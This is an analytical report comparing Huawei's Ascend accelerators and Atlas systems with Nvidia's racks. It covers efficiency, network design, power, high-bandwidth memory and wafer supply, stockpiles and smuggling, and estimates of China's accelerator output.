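On these figures, the gap in performance per watt with Nvidia's GB200 rack grows from 2.3-fold for the 910C to fourfold for the 950DT in its cabinet, even without counting the separate communications cabinets. The comparison is probably too harsh on the newer chip, because Huawei's figures appear to be maximum power ratings, while the CloudMatrix figure is an estimate of total system power. Still, the cabinet would have to draw less than 58 kilowatts to match the CloudMatrix's 16-bit performance per watt. A real decline in efficiency is plausible, since the 910C used many dies from TSMC and the 950 depends on SMIC.

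The chips in the cabinet also fall short of Huawei's headline specification. The cabinet's 58.8 PFLOPS in FP8 works out to 919 TFLOPS per chip, 8 percent below the 1,000 that Xu announced, and each chip has 96 gigabytes of memory instead of 144. Lockwood lists three versions of the 950DT with different numbers of working cores. Chipmakers commonly sell partly defective dies as slower versions to raise usable yield.

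### Nvidia's gain with Rubin

Nvidia's efficiency is also improving. According to Epoch AI, Nvidia claims that Rubin delivers 5.4 times the performance per megawatt of Blackwell. *Vera Rubin NVL72 vs GB200 NVL72* (Ibarra, Shan and Nishball, 2026) gives the same figure in its analysis of tests that the cloud company CoreWeave ran on a pre-production rack. The tests measured how many tokens per second the rack generated per megawatt when running the model DeepSeek-R1.

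The gain depends mostly on how fast each user receives an answer. Ibarra and colleagues found that Rubin produced about twice as much per megawatt as a current GB300 rack at speeds of up to 100 tokens per second for each user, and about four times as much at 200. The factor of 5.4 applies at 300 tokens per second, the GB300 rack's top speed, at which it could serve very few users. So 5.4 is a fair figure for a premium fast service, but it overstates Rubin's general efficiency gain.

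Nvidia's own headline figures are higher. It advertises a tenfold gain from the same CoreWeave tests by comparing Rubin with a Blackwell rack running 2025 software. *Up to 30x More Work Per Watt* claims a gain of up to thirtyfold for AI agents, which work through very long inputs over many steps.

A doubling is the safest estimate of Rubin's gain to use in a comparison with Huawei. If it also holds for work other than inference, the fourfold gap between the GB200 rack and the Atlas 950 cabinet becomes about eightfold with Rubin. This estimate is rough because it combines a ratio of peak speeds with a measured gain in inference.

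### The Atlas 950 SuperPoD and its layered network

Huawei's next step is a much larger scale-up domain. According to Xu's announcement, the Atlas 950 SuperPoD connects 8,192 Ascend 950DT chips in 128 compute cabinets, with another 32 cabinets for communications, and occupies 1,000 square metres. It is rated at 8 EFLOPS in FP8. At Huawei's power rating per cabinet, the compute cabinets alone would draw 12.8 megawatts.

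Epoch AI's comparison of the two companies' systems gives the speed at which each chip can send data into the fastest network:

| System | Chips in the domain | Sending speed per chip (TB/s) | Planned or actual date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei CloudMatrix 384 | 384 | 0.4 | On sale |
| Huawei Atlas 950 | 8,192 | 1.0 | Late 2026 |
| Huawei Atlas 960 | 15,488 | 1.1 | Late 2027 |
| Nvidia NVL72 (Blackwell) | 72 | 0.9 | On sale |
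| Nvidia NVL72 (Rubin) | 72 | 1.8 | Second half of 2026 |
| Nvidia NVL576 (Rubin Ultra) | 576 | 1.8 | 2028 |

Xu compared the Atlas 950 with Nvidia's Rubin rack and said Huawei's system had 6.7 times the computing power. It uses 114 times as many chips, so Xu's comparison implies that each Rubin chip is about 17 times as fast as a 950DT.

So far Huawei has shown smaller versions. The machine displayed in Shanghai in July 2026 had 1,024 chips, according to Tao's *从Atlas 950 SuperPoD真机首秀，看WAIC 2026释放的信号* (2026). ChinaTechNews' *Huawei Massing 8,192-Chip Supernode Strategic Offensive to Smash Computing Bottlenecks* (2026) described a machine of the same size ahead of an October conference. Huawei's product page also lists 1,024 chips as the maximum. The first cluster of 950DTs began work in November and cost about $150 million, according to ServerNews' *Huawei представила первый «экспортный»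 ИИ-кластер на базе ускорителей Ascend 950DT* (2026). This cluster is evidence that the chip is in service, but not that 8,192 of them work as one machine.

The number 1,024 comes from the structure of the network. *UB-Mesh* (Liao, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a paper by Huawei engineers, describes a design with three levels. In each rack, 64 chips form a grid of eight by eight. Each chip links directly to the seven others in its row and the seven in its column, and reaches the remaining 49 through another chip. Sixteen racks, connected in a similar way, make a pod of 1,024 chips. Large switches then join eight pods into a system of 8,192.

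Liao and colleagues calculate that the design needs 98 percent fewer large switches and 93 percent fewer optical modules than a conventional network that gives every chip equal access to every other. The tradeoff is that the speed of communication between two chips depends on where they are.

Huawei's figure of 1 terabyte per second is injection bandwidth, the total that one chip can send into the network over all its links. The chip cannot necessarily send data to one other chip that fast. Two Atlas 650E servers, for example, can join their 16 chips so that each has a direct link to the 15 others. Huawei puts each chip's total bandwidth at 1,680 gigabytes per second counting both directions, so a chip can send 840. Divided among 15 links, that is only 56 gigabytes per second directly to any one neighbour. In Nvidia's Blackwell rack, a chip can send its full 900 gigabytes per second to any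 other.

Liao and colleagues designed a routing method that lets software send data to the same destination over several routes at once, but each detour takes up links that other chips may need. Bisection bandwidth, the rate at which one half of the machine can send data to the other half, would be a better measure for the whole system. Epoch AI notes that Huawei publishes neither this figure nor the bandwidth between pairs of chips.

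The older CloudMatrix does not have this limitation, since all its chips can send at full speed at the same time. *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (2025) reports that the chips lose less than 3 percent of their bandwidth when they communicate between servers instead of within one. Huawei could not keep all the chips sending at full speed at once in a system with thousands of them.

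Like Huawei, Google builds systems of this size. It connects 9,216 of its own accelerators in one domain, where communication speed also depends on the accelerators' positions.

### Which workloads suit a large domain

A layered network works well if most of the traffic stays local, as it largely does in training. Developers can divide the work among chips by splitting each layer of the model (tensor parallelism) or each long text (sequence parallelism), and both require chips to exchange partial results constantly. In data parallelism, groups of chips hold full copies of the model, work on different texts and compare results only at the end of each step. In a two-trillion-parameter model that Liao and colleagues analysed, tensor and sequence parallelism accounted for 97 percent of the traffic and data parallelism for 1.3 percent. Tensor parallelism usually involves only 8 to 64 neighbouring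 chips, which fit in one of Huawei's racks.

Liao and colleagues simulated training on an 8,000-chip system and found that their rack design reached 93 to 96 percent of the speed of a rack in which switches connect all chips equally. However, the result comes from Huawei's own simulator. Both versions also used the same layered network between racks, so the test provides little evidence about traffic that crosses the whole system.

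Judging by the traffic figures, a very large domain also has limited benefit. If nearly all communication stays within 64 chips, Nvidia's 72-chip rack can hold it too, with much faster chips. Huawei also expects some loss from scaling. Xu projects that the Atlas 960 will have 3.75 times the peak speed of the Atlas 950 but train models only 3.2 times as fast.

Inference with mixture-of-experts models suits large clusters better. Such a model contains many parts, called experts, and sends each token to only a few of them. With hundreds of chips, each chip can hold just one or two experts, so it has less to store and read. The messages between chips are also small. Huawei puts 96 percent of them at two bytes, according to Epoch AI, so the bandwidth of each link matters less than how quickly a chip can send and receive a message.

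The CloudMatrix paper tested this with DeepSeek-R1, a mixture-of-experts model with 671 billion parameters, spread across enough dies for each to hold a single expert. The model kept its accuracy on 16 benchmarks after conversion to 8-bit integers, which the 910C can process at about 1,500 trillion operations per second. In decode, each chip produced 1,943 tokens per second. Relative to peak speed, this was better than published results for Nvidia's H100 and the H800, the H100's variant for China. For this kind of work, poor software doesn't seem to add to Huawei's efficiency gap.

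The system's output falls sharply when it has to serve each user faster. It produced 1,943 tokens per second for each chip in a test where each user waited up to 50 milliseconds for a token, or received about 20 tokens a second. When the testers cut the wait to 15 milliseconds, output fell 72 percent, to 538 tokens per second for each chip. Blackwell also loses output as it serves each user faster, but it remains usable at up to 300 tokens per second per user.

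Using larger clusters works least well for tasks in which distant chips must constantly exchange large amounts of data, such as tensor parallelism across several racks. The data passes through shared links, and the chips draw power while they wait for it.

### Whether plentiful electricity cancels the lag

Patel and colleagues argue that the CloudMatrix's power use is not a serious handicap in China. Since 2011, the country has added generating capacity equal to that of the whole US grid, so its data centres have enough power to run several inefficient chips in place of one efficient chip.

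Electricity is a small part of the total cost of a CloudMatrix. Lockwood puts its price at $8.2 million. At an illustrative 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, running it at full power for a year costs about $390,000. Nvidia racks with the same total speed would use about $170,000 of electricity, so the CloudMatrix's inefficiency costs about $220,000 a year, which over five years comes to 14 percent of the purchase price. The two bills would be equal only if American electricity cost 2.3 times as much as Chinese electricity.

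It is less clear whether China has spare power where its data centres need it. The figure for national capacity dates from April 2025 and doesn't show how much power any one site could draw in 2026. Much of China's coal, wind and solar power is in the north and west, far from the coastal cities where most of its technology companies operate. Companies can move some of their computing to those regions. DeepSeek's planned site in Inner Mongolia, with at least 160,000 950DTs, would need about 250 megawatts for its compute cabinets. But the first 950DT cluster is in a southern coastal city.

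Buildings may limit large clusters more than electricity supply does. Huawei's 100-kilowatt cabinets need liquid cooling, which many existing machine rooms lack. Tao reports that Huawei offers an air-cooled system for such rooms, the Atlas 850E, but it connects only up to 96 chips. An operator whose building lacks liquid cooling therefore can't use the large domains that are supposed to make up for weak chips, even if it has plenty of electricity.

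China probably has too few chips for power to limit its computing. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million accelerators in 2026. Even at 1.8 kilowatts each, the highest figure for any of the Huawei systems above, they would need only 2.7 gigawatts. China has added several hundred times that much capacity since 2011. Patel and colleagues themselves conclude that China is short of silicon and has enough power. Cheap electricity lets China use inefficient chips without a penalty, but more electricity would not give it more computing.

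Efficiency matters more to American companies than to Chinese ones. Nvidia's estimated 5.9 million chips for 2026 would need about 12 gigawatts at 2 kilowatts each, the power per chip in a GB200 rack, though some will go to countries other than the United States. If a site can't get more power, chips that do twice as much computing per megawatt double its total computing. Rubin's efficiency gain therefore partly offsets China's advantage in building power stations.

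Larger clusters also fail more often because they have more parts. If failures are independent, the average time between them in a cluster is the average for one part divided by the number of parts. Tao cites Meta's training of Llama 3.1 on 16,000 chips, which was interrupted 419 times in 54 days, or about once every three hours. With five times as many chips and the same failure rate per chip, a run would stop about every 37 minutes.

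Huawei's designers have tried to prevent this. Xu says that the company has made its optical links 100 times more reliable and that they switch away from a faulty path so quickly that the software doesn't notice. Liao and colleagues put a spare chip in every rack of 64 to take over when another fails. The strongest evidence in Huawei's favour is that customers have installed more than 1,000 systems based on the 910C, according to TechNode's *Huawei unveils what it calls the industry’s first NPO-based Ascend 960 supernode* (2026). But those systems have at most 384 chips each, and the number installed doesn't show how often they fail.

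The Ascend 960 generation should use fewer optical parts. Lockwood lists a 4,096-chip system, the Atlas 960E, in which 5,500 optical units mounted close to the chips replace 48,000 ordinary modules. This should reduce failures and probably the network's power use.

Even with cheap power and a reliable network, Huawei needs many more chips than Nvidia to reach the same computing speed. Matching the 16-bit speed of one 72-chip Nvidia GB200 rack takes about 230 Ascend 910Cs, or about 370 of the 950DTs in Huawei's cabinets. Those 370 chips contain 740 logic dies, compared with 144 in Nvidia's rack. They also need about 36 terabytes of high-bandwidth memory, 2.6 times as much as the Nvidia chips, and this memory is the part that Huawei finds hardest to get.

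## What limits the number of accelerators China can make

Every accelerator needs logic dies, memory and a package to hold them, and a surplus of one cannot make up for a shortage of another. The part that runs out first therefore sets the number that a company can finish in a year:

N = y × min(D ÷ d, M ÷ m, P)

D is the supply of good logic dies, and d is the number in each accelerator. M is the supply of HBM stacks, and m is the number in each accelerator. P is the number of packages the packaging lines can assemble, and y is the share that work.

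The Ascend 910C, for example, has two logic dies and eight HBM stacks. With two million dies and four million stacks, Huawei could assemble 500,000 chips, leaving half the dies unused. At a packaging yield of 80 percent, which Epoch AI assumes, 400,000 would work. Making more dies would not raise that total, because Huawei would need ten more stacks for each additional working chip.

### From wafer to finished chip

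A foundry builds a logic die in layers and prints each layer's pattern with a lithography machine. Export controls keep the most advanced machines, which use extreme ultraviolet light, out of China. So SMIC prints its finest layers in several passes with older machines, which slows production and raises the cost and the risk of errors.

HBM starts as ordinary DRAM, the working memory of computers and phones. The maker etches vertical holes through the silicon, fills them with copper and grinds the wafer down to a few hundredths of a millimetre. It then cuts the wafer into dies and stacks eight or twelve of them, and one bad die or joint can ruin the stack.

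Packaging comes last, so a failure at this stage can waste working parts, which for a 910C means two logic dies and eight memory stacks. If memory is scarce, raising the packaging yield from 80 to 90 percent produces 12.5 percent more chips from the same number of stacks.

Packaging capacity is the least documented of the three constraints. Zhang (2026), in *Several Chinese chipmakers post upbeat Q3 earnings*, reports that analysts think packaging, HBM and manufacturing capacity all constrain Chinese output, but gives no figures. Epoch AI assumes that HBM is the limit through 2028. If packaging or logic dies run short first, its estimates of Chinese-made output are too high.

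Epoch AI assumes that making an accelerator takes five months from the start of its memory wafer, so a wafer started after July adds nothing to that year's output. Expanding a factory in the autumn therefore mostly raises the next year's total.

### How many accelerators one wafer yields

A simple model of yield assumes that defects fall at random across the wafer and that a single defect ruins a die:

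yield = e^(−area × defect density)

SMIC doesn't publish its defect density. Epoch AI's phone-chip example, with a 70 percent yield for a die of 137 square millimetres, implies 0.26 defects per square centimetre. The table applies that density to Huawei's last two accelerators to illustrate how die size affects yield, not to estimate SMIC's real output.

| | Ascend 910C | Ascend 950 |
|---|---|---|
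| Area of each logic die | 665 mm² | 400 mm² |
| Whole dies on a 300 mm wafer | 80 | 143 |
| Yield | 18% | 35% |
| Good dies per wafer | 14 | 50 |
| Two-die packages per wafer | 7 | 25 |
| TPP per package | 12,500 | 8,000 |
| TPP per wafer | 87,500 | 200,000 |

The weaker chip gives 2.3 times as much total processing performance per wafer. Huawei's switch to smaller dies therefore increased its lag per chip but also raised the computing power it can get from SMIC. In *The $100 Billion Question* (2026), TechInsights likewise argues for small dies joined by advanced packaging, which it expects to bring reasonable yields and large volumes.

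The 950's advantage shrinks as a process matures and defects become rarer. At 0.1 defects per square centimetre, it would give only 1.5 times the TPP per wafer. The model also underestimates the usable output of both chips, because Huawei can switch off a faulty core and sell the die as a slower version.

### SMIC's capacity and Huawei's own factories

The best public estimate of China's capacity to make advanced logic chips is more than a year old. In *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) put SMIC's capacity at 7 nm and below at 45,000 wafers a month by the end of 2025, 60,000 by the end of 2026 and 80,000 by the end of 2027. They call these figures conservative.

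Ascend chips need only a small part of SMIC's advanced capacity. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make about 1.07 million chips of the 950 type in 2026. With the yields in the table and a fifth of the packages failing, these would take about 4,500 wafers a month, or 7 to 10 percent of that capacity. Patel and colleagues similarly find that a single-digit percentage is enough for more than a million dies. Their baseline scenario, in which SMIC gives Ascend chips modestly more capacity, needs at most 20,000 wafers a month. They write that this would produce millions of dies per month, but they probably mean per year, because 20,000 wafers have room for only 1.6 million dies of the 910C's size, before any defects.

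The rest of the capacity has other customers. A wafer that yields 50 good dies for the Ascend 950 would yield about 320 phone chips, and Patel and colleagues think phone chips have been the better business for SMIC. Huawei could make fewer phone chips to make more accelerators. Other Chinese phone makers, such as Xiaomi and Oppo, can still have their chips made at TSMC, so China would still have a supply of phones.

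More recent reports suggest that SMIC is busy but don't show how many wafers go into accelerators. *SMIC posts record $3B quarter and hikes wafer prices* (James, 2026) reports that SMIC used 93.7 percent of its capacity in the second quarter of 2026 and raised its prices. That figure covers the whole company, including its many older lines. Revenue rose another 6.1 percent in the third quarter, to $3.19 billion, according to *SMIC's Q3 net profit more than doubles* (Ma, 2026). SMIC's co-chief executive credited demand for AI-related chips, but gave as examples power-management chips, specialty memory and controllers, which go into servers around the accelerators and don't need a 7 nm process.

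Huawei is also building its own factories. Patel and colleagues report that it spent $7.3 billion on chipmaking equipment in 2024, 27 percent more than in 2023, which made it the world's fourth-largest buyer. It had bought almost none in 2022. It has also created a toolmaker, SiCarrier, to copy foreign machines. Some reports in 2025 suggested that factories linked to Huawei could together outproduce SMIC by 2026. That probably hasn't happened for advanced chips, since James still called SMIC China's only 7 nm-class foundry in August. But a foundry makes chips for other companies, so James's description may leave out factories that serve only Huawei.

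### The stockpiles of dies and memory

Until 2026, Huawei could avoid most of these limits because it had stockpiled foreign parts. Patel and colleagues count more than 2.9 million Ascend dies that Huawei obtained illicitly from TSMC, enough for 1.45 million 910Cs. According to Epoch AI, Huawei bought about $500 million of TSMC's 7 nm wafers in 2024 through the company Sophgo.

The stock of memory was about as large. The United States announced its export controls on high-bandwidth memory (HBM) on 2 December 2024 and required full compliance by 31 December. Samsung shipped seven million HBM stacks to China that month. AI Frontiers' *High-Bandwidth Memory* values them at more than $1 billion. Patel and colleagues count 13 million stacks in total, including earlier shipments and other suppliers. Each 910C uses eight stacks, so this is enough for 1.6 million chips.

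Huawei's TSMC dies alone would have run out slightly before its memory. With SMIC's dies added, memory became the limit. Patel and colleagues estimated that Huawei had enough dies for nearly 1.2 million accelerators in 2025 but enough high-bandwidth memory (HBM) for only about 800,000.

For 2026 they expected the shortage to get much worse. With the foreign stock gone, Huawei would depend on CXMT, which they thought could make about two million memory stacks, enough for 250,000 to 300,000 910Cs. China's logic capacity could support more than five million, though that is an extreme case because it assumes Huawei gets all the leading-edge capacity. At the yields in the table, five million 910Cs would take about 60,000 wafers a month, which is all SMIC was expected to have at the end of 2026. Even a tenth of that capacity would make more dies than the memory could use.

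Patel and colleagues also point to the 2025 trade talks, in which Beijing asked Washington to relax controls on HBM but not on lithography machines or access to TSMC. This is weaker evidence, because a government may ask for what it thinks it can get.

### What Huawei did about memory in 2026

The forecast was roughly right about HBM but did not account for accelerators made with slower types of memory. Patel and colleagues had dismissed these types as unsuitable for leading models, but Huawei probably used one in the Ascend 950PR. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make 750,000 of these chips in 2026, half of its total accelerator production that year.

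Huawei describes the 950PR's memory as HBM developed in-house, according to a report relayed by TrendForce. Epoch AI thinks it is closer to LPDDR, the low-power memory used in phones, for three reasons. The bandwidth is only half that of the 910C for the same 128 gigabytes. In a picture said to show the chip, the memory modules sit too far from the logic dies for HBM. And CXMT could make LPDDR in large amounts by early 2026 but very little HBM. One of Nvidia's workstation cards reaches the same 1.6 terabytes per second with graphics memory, so this bandwidth doesn't require HBM. A custom design somewhere between HBM and LPDDR is also possible.

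The older 910C uses up what remains of the foreign stockpile. Epoch AI calculates the remainder as follows, with all figures in millions of stacks:

- Huawei's assumed share of the stockpile: 80% of 13 = 10.4
- Used in 300,000 Ascend 910Bs, with four stacks each and 80% packaging yield: 1.5
- Used in 610,000 Ascend 910Cs, with eight stacks each and the same yield: 6.1
- Left at the start of 2026: 10.4 − 1.5 − 6.1 = 2.8

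These 2.8 million stacks are enough for 280,000 working 910Cs. The result depends heavily on the first line, which is a guess that Huawei got 80 percent of the stockpile. If it got 70 percent, only enough for 150,000 chips would remain. Epoch AI also assumes that smuggled stacks went into 910Cs in 2025, which left enough of the stockpile for another 150,000 chips in 2026 and brings the total to 430,000.

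Huawei can't use the old memory stacks in its newest chip, the Ascend 950DT, which takes four stacks and needs about 1 terabyte per second from each. The 910C gets only 0.4 terabytes per second from each of its eight stacks. The 950DT therefore depends on new memory from CXMT, the smaller maker XMC, or smugglers.

Epoch AI estimates that CXMT and XMC can supply enough memory for 240,000 950DTs in 2026. This is close to the 250,000 to 300,000 HBM-based chips that Patel and colleagues had forecast from domestic memory, but it requires fewer stacks, because the 950DT has half as many as the 910C. The estimate also assumes the 96-gigabyte version of the 950DT, rather than the 144-gigabyte one. The smaller version probably has stacks of eight dies instead of twelve, because Huawei lists the same bandwidth of 4 terabytes per second for both. A 144-gigabyte chip with one of its four stacks disabled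 would instead have 108 gigabytes and only 3 terabytes per second. Eight-die stacks are easier for CXMT to make, and the same amount of memory supplies 50 percent more chips.

### Smuggled memory

Smugglers have hidden HBM inside other products. Patel and colleagues trace one scheme, in which non-functional chips carried HBM into China, to the companies CoAsia Electronics and Faraday, and believe it has stopped. *China's CXMT Is Set to Challenge DRAM Incumbents* (Wang, Xie and Patel, 2026) describes other routes that were still open in June 2026. Chinese companies buy through foreign offices or partners in third countries. Some firms ship partly assembled modules that don't count as finished accelerators, and the HBM is then removed in China and put into domestic chips.

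Epoch AI estimates the volume of smuggled memory from the two companies' monthly revenue. It counts sales above the usual level as smuggled, and assumes that the memory sells for $15 per gigabyte and that Huawei gets 80 percent of it. That is enough for about 80,000 950DTs in 2026. Epoch AI calls the method highly speculative. Sources told Reuters for *China's CXMT to start advanced AI memory production despite poor yields* (2026) that HBM from unofficial channels can cost several times the normal price. At $45 per gigabyte, the same revenue would represent enough memory for only about 27,000 chips.

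Smuggling of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) probably can't grow enough to replace domestic supply. According to Epoch AI, buying ten times as much HBM as Chinese makers are likely to provide Huawei in 2028 would cost more than $40 billion, even at $15 per gigabyte. The three foreign HBM makers are also short of capacity, so Wang and colleagues expect them to be less willing to risk violating export controls for Chinese buyers.

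### CXMT's slow start in HBM

China doesn't lack memory factories. Wang and colleagues expect CXMT to have capacity for about 350,000 DRAM wafers a month by the end of 2026, nearly as many as Micron, but they think only about 30,000 of these will go into HBM.

One reason is yield. Wang and colleagues estimate that 35 percent of CXMT's dies for HBM3, the generation before HBM3E, pass testing and that 70 percent of eight-die stacks then survive assembly. Together, these rates give a total yield of about 25 percent.

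Taller stacks are harder to make. If each layer has the same independent chance of success, a 70 percent yield for eight layers means that about 95.6 percent of layers succeed. The yield for twelve layers would then be 0.956¹², or about 58 percent, and the total yield would fall to about 20 percent. In October 2026, Reuters put CXMT's HBM3E yield in a similar range, at 20 to 30 percent, compared with about 70 percent at SK Hynix, the market leader.

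The other reason is profit. A wafer of ordinary DRAM holds more than three times as many bits as a wafer of HBM, according to Wang and colleagues, and the worldwide memory shortage has made those bits very valuable. CXMT's operating margin was about 70 percent in the first quarter of 2026, with almost no revenue from HBM. Its stock market listing plan doesn't mention HBM. Wang and colleagues nonetheless expect the government to push CXMT towards HBM, and their forecast includes that pressure.

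The table shows their forecast and what it means for finished chips. The last column adds Epoch AI's five-month delay and assumes that CXMT increases its HBM production steadily through each year.

| Year | HBM wafers per month at year end | Share of CXMT's capacity | HBM wafers that reach finished chips during the year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 5,000 | 2% | Not calculated |
| 2026 | 30,000 | 9% | About 110,000 |
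| 2027 | 55,000 | 13% | About 385,000 |
| 2028 | 100,000 | 20% | About 725,000 |

Multiplying 30,000 wafers a month by twelve gives 360,000 for 2026, which is more than three times too many. Epoch AI finds that the timing of the ramp and the delay together cut its own 2026 estimate to a quarter of what it would otherwise be. The delay also means that 2027 will probably be much better for Huawei. Even if yields stay the same, three and a half times as many HBM wafers will reach finished chips as in 2026.

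Reports from the second half of 2026 suggest that the increase in Chinese HBM production may be late. In August, Reuters' *China's CXMT makes breakthrough in advanced memory chips, the Information reports* described HBM3E production in small quantities, with expansion planned for 2027. In late October, Reuters expected limited production to begin within two months. In testing, the memory performed more like SK Hynix's HBM3 than its HBM3E. *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* (Downing, 2026) reported on 25 November that no Chinese memory maker was producing HBM in volume yet, and that Huawei was shipping its own HBM but had not named the source.

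This is hard to reconcile with 240,000 950DTs made from domestic HBM in 2026, which would need nearly a million good stacks. Epoch AI's estimate may be too high, or the memory may come from somewhere else. Reports about CXMT's HBM3E may also leave out the custom HBM that Wang and colleagues say Huawei and CXMT will have, which doesn't follow the industry's standards.

### Whether memory or wafers are scarcer now

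Companies' actions show the memory shortage. CXMT is starting to produce advanced memory even though it must scrap or rework most of what it makes and could earn more from ordinary DRAM. Its sources told Reuters that Chinese chipmakers can't get enough advanced memory to raise output. Huawei, Cambricon and two smaller designers have raised prices by 20 to 50 percent as memory costs rose. This reporting matters because the two main estimates aren't independent. Epoch AI takes its wafer figures from SemiAnalysis, which published the work of both Patel and colleagues and Wang and colleagues.

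There is some evidence that wafer supply also limits production. Liang and Li (2026), in *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity*, call that capacity a more immediate constraint than the ability to design chips. They don't compare wafers with memory, so their claim can be true even if memory is the tighter limit. Popa (2026), in *CXMT to start AI memory production*, reports that Cambricon's sales fell short of expectations as chip supply tightened. Smaller designers such as Cambricon may well wait longer for wafers than Huawei does.

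Huawei's choices are also hard to explain if logic dies are plentiful. The 950's small dies save wafers but not memory. The 910C has a TPP of 98 per gigabyte of memory, while the 96-gigabyte 950DT has only 83. The 950PR doesn't need HBM, so an HBM shortage can't explain why its number is limited to 750,000. The limit could instead be wafers, the price of ordinary memory, or demand for a chip that is good mainly at prefill. HBM very likely limits the number of chips such as the 950DT, which suit training and decode, but probably not the number of every Chinese accelerator.

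### More optimistic forecasts of Chinese memory

Forecasts of CXMT's total capacity have risen. In September 2025, Patel and colleagues expected it to reach 490,000 DRAM wafers a month in 2030. Nine months later, Wang and colleagues expected 500,000 by the end of 2028. Epoch AI thinks CXMT could increase its HBM wafers tenfold between the end of 2026 and 2030 if it triples its total capacity and uses more than 30 percent of it for HBM.

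Other companies could add to this. YMTC, which has mainly made storage chips until now, is building a factory in Wuhan for 2027 and plans to use about half of it for DRAM, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's CXMT and YMTC to memory output*. TrendForce cites a report that YMTC is working on the vertical connections that HBM needs. Wccftech's *China's Premiere Memory Maker Hits HBM3 Roadblock* reports that the packaging firm JCET has shown an HBM3E design that aims for 960 gigabytes per second per stack. A 950DT needs slightly more than that.

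In Epoch AI's most optimistic case, all Chinese makers together would start two million DRAM wafers a month at the end of 2030, 30 percent of them for HBM. That would be 18 times as many HBM wafers as at the end of 2026. The two million total is well above the 1.4 million that some analysts expect.

All these forecasts assume that Chinese makers can buy the equipment. In 2025, Patel and colleagues found that CXMT had not yet installed the tools to convert its ordinary lines to HBM. They expected it to do so eventually, because Japanese suppliers could still sell it machines for the vertical connections, and older bonding machines also work, though more slowly. AI Frontiers reports that Chinese companies kept buying HBM tools in the year after the controls. Tighter rules on these machines, and on the packaging firms that stack the dies, would slow the conversion.

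Yield matters as much as equipment. If CXMT raised its total yield from 25 percent to SK Hynix's 70 percent, it would get 2.8 times as much HBM from the same wafers. Huawei would have to share that supply with Cambricon, Alibaba and others, which are increasing their own accelerator production. Epoch AI assumes that Huawei's share of CXMT's HBM falls from 75 percent in 2026 to 65 percent in 2028.

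### When memory stops being the main limit

Epoch AI expects that by 2028 the weakness of Huawei's chips will explain almost as much of Huawei's gap in output with Nvidia as its shortage of memory does. It estimates that Nvidia has 73 times as much usable HBM in 2026 as Chinese makers supply to Huawei, and that this ratio will fall to 11 by 2028. Over the same period, it expects Nvidia's lead in computing power per gigabyte of memory to grow from 2.7-fold to 9-fold.

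Memory can still limit the number of chips at that point. Epoch AI estimates that domestic HBM would support just under a million H100-equivalents in 2028. An Ascend 960 is roughly equal to an H100, so that memory would supply about the same number of 960s. The 960 uses the same process as the 950 and is twice as fast, so it probably needs about twice the silicon. At the yields in the table, a million 960s would take about 8,000 wafers a month, a tenth of the capacity SMIC should have at the end of 2027.

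By 2030 the supply of wafers could also limit production. In Epoch AI's most optimistic case for memory, Huawei has enough HBM for roughly 3 to 4.5 million Ascend 980s, each eight times as fast as a 950. If that speed comes from more silicon, on a process 20 percent denser than today's, each chip would need about 13 dies of the 950's size. Huawei would then use roughly 80,000 to 120,000 wafers a month, at least as many as SMIC's entire advanced capacity at the end of 2027. A defect density of 0.1 per square centimetre would cut the number of wafers needed by almost half, but wafers would still no longer be plentiful, and packages with that much silicon would be very hard to assemble.

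If Huawei paired less memory with each unit of computing power, it would reach the wafer limit sooner. Epoch AI notes that Nvidia may do this with Rubin Ultra because HBM is scarce for everyone. Nvidia would get the extra logic from TSMC's denser process, but Huawei would have to get it from SMIC, where the same number of transistors takes about twice the area and a larger share of the dies fail.

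## Estimates of how many accelerators China makes

Huawei doesn't publish how many Ascend accelerators it makes, so outsiders have to estimate the number. Published estimates for 2025 range from 200,000 to 812,000.

The lowest estimate comes from the US Commerce Department and the highest from IDC, a market research firm that counts shipments inside China. Khaleej Times' *Chinese chipmakers claim nearly half of of local market* (2026) gives IDC's count for 2025, and TechNode's *Nvidia’s China AI-chip share falls to 34% as Huawei reaches 28%* (2026) gives its count for the first half of 2026. For all of 2026, Epoch AI estimates 1.5 million accelerators, the same number the Wall Street Journal reported Huawei expects to ship. Patel and colleagues, who write for SemiAnalysis, had forecast far fewer.

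| Source | Published | Period | What the figure counts | Units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patel and colleagues | September 2025 | 2024 | Ascends with dies from TSMC or SMIC | 507,000 |
| Epoch AI | 2026 | 2024 | Ascend 910Bs and 910Cs | 450,000 |
| US Commerce Department | 2025 | 2025 | Ascends, possibly only those made in China | 200,000 |
| Patel and colleagues | September 2025 | 2025 | Ascends with dies from TSMC or SMIC | 805,000 |
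| Epoch AI | Mid-2026 | 2025 | Ascends produced | 800,000 |
| IDC | April 2026 | 2025 | Huawei cards shipped in China | 812,000 |
| IDC | April 2026 | 2025 | Cards shipped in China by all Chinese makers | 1.65 million |
| Patel and colleagues | September 2025 | 2026 | 910Cs that Chinese HBM could supply | 250,000–300,000 |
| Epoch AI | Mid-2026 | 2026 | Ascends produced | 1.5 million |
| Wall Street Journal | By mid-2026 | 2026 | Ascends that Huawei expects to ship | 1.5 million |
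| IDC | October 2026 | First half of 2026 | Huawei cards shipped in China | 572,000 |

The estimates for Huawei in 2025 are close together, except for the Commerce Department's, but they aren't all independent. Epoch AI compared several analysts' figures and mostly followed SemiAnalysis's, because SemiAnalysis's work was the most detailed. IDC's figure of 812,000 is better confirmation because it seems to be a separate count.

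Analysts disagree more about which chips Huawei made than about how many. SemiAnalysis estimates that Huawei made 152,000 of the older 910B and 653,000 of the 910C in 2025, while the investment firm Bernstein estimates 350,000 of each. SemiAnalysis' total is only 15 percent higher than Bernstein's, but it represents about 45 percent more computing power because the 910C is about 2.5 times as fast as the 910B.

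### Why the counts differ

Some estimates are of dies and others are of finished accelerators. A 910C has two logic dies, so a count of dies can make output look twice as large. Patel and colleagues expected SMIC to make 1 million 910Cs and almost 500,000 910Bs in 2025, but they say in the same article that Huawei could have finished at most 1.175 million Ascends that year, even with unlimited HBM. These statements are consistent only if the first is about dies, in which case the million would make 500,000 910Cs. Similarly, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in late 2025 that the company had shipped six million Blackwell GPUs, but according to Epoch AI he was counting dies, and the number of packages was three million.

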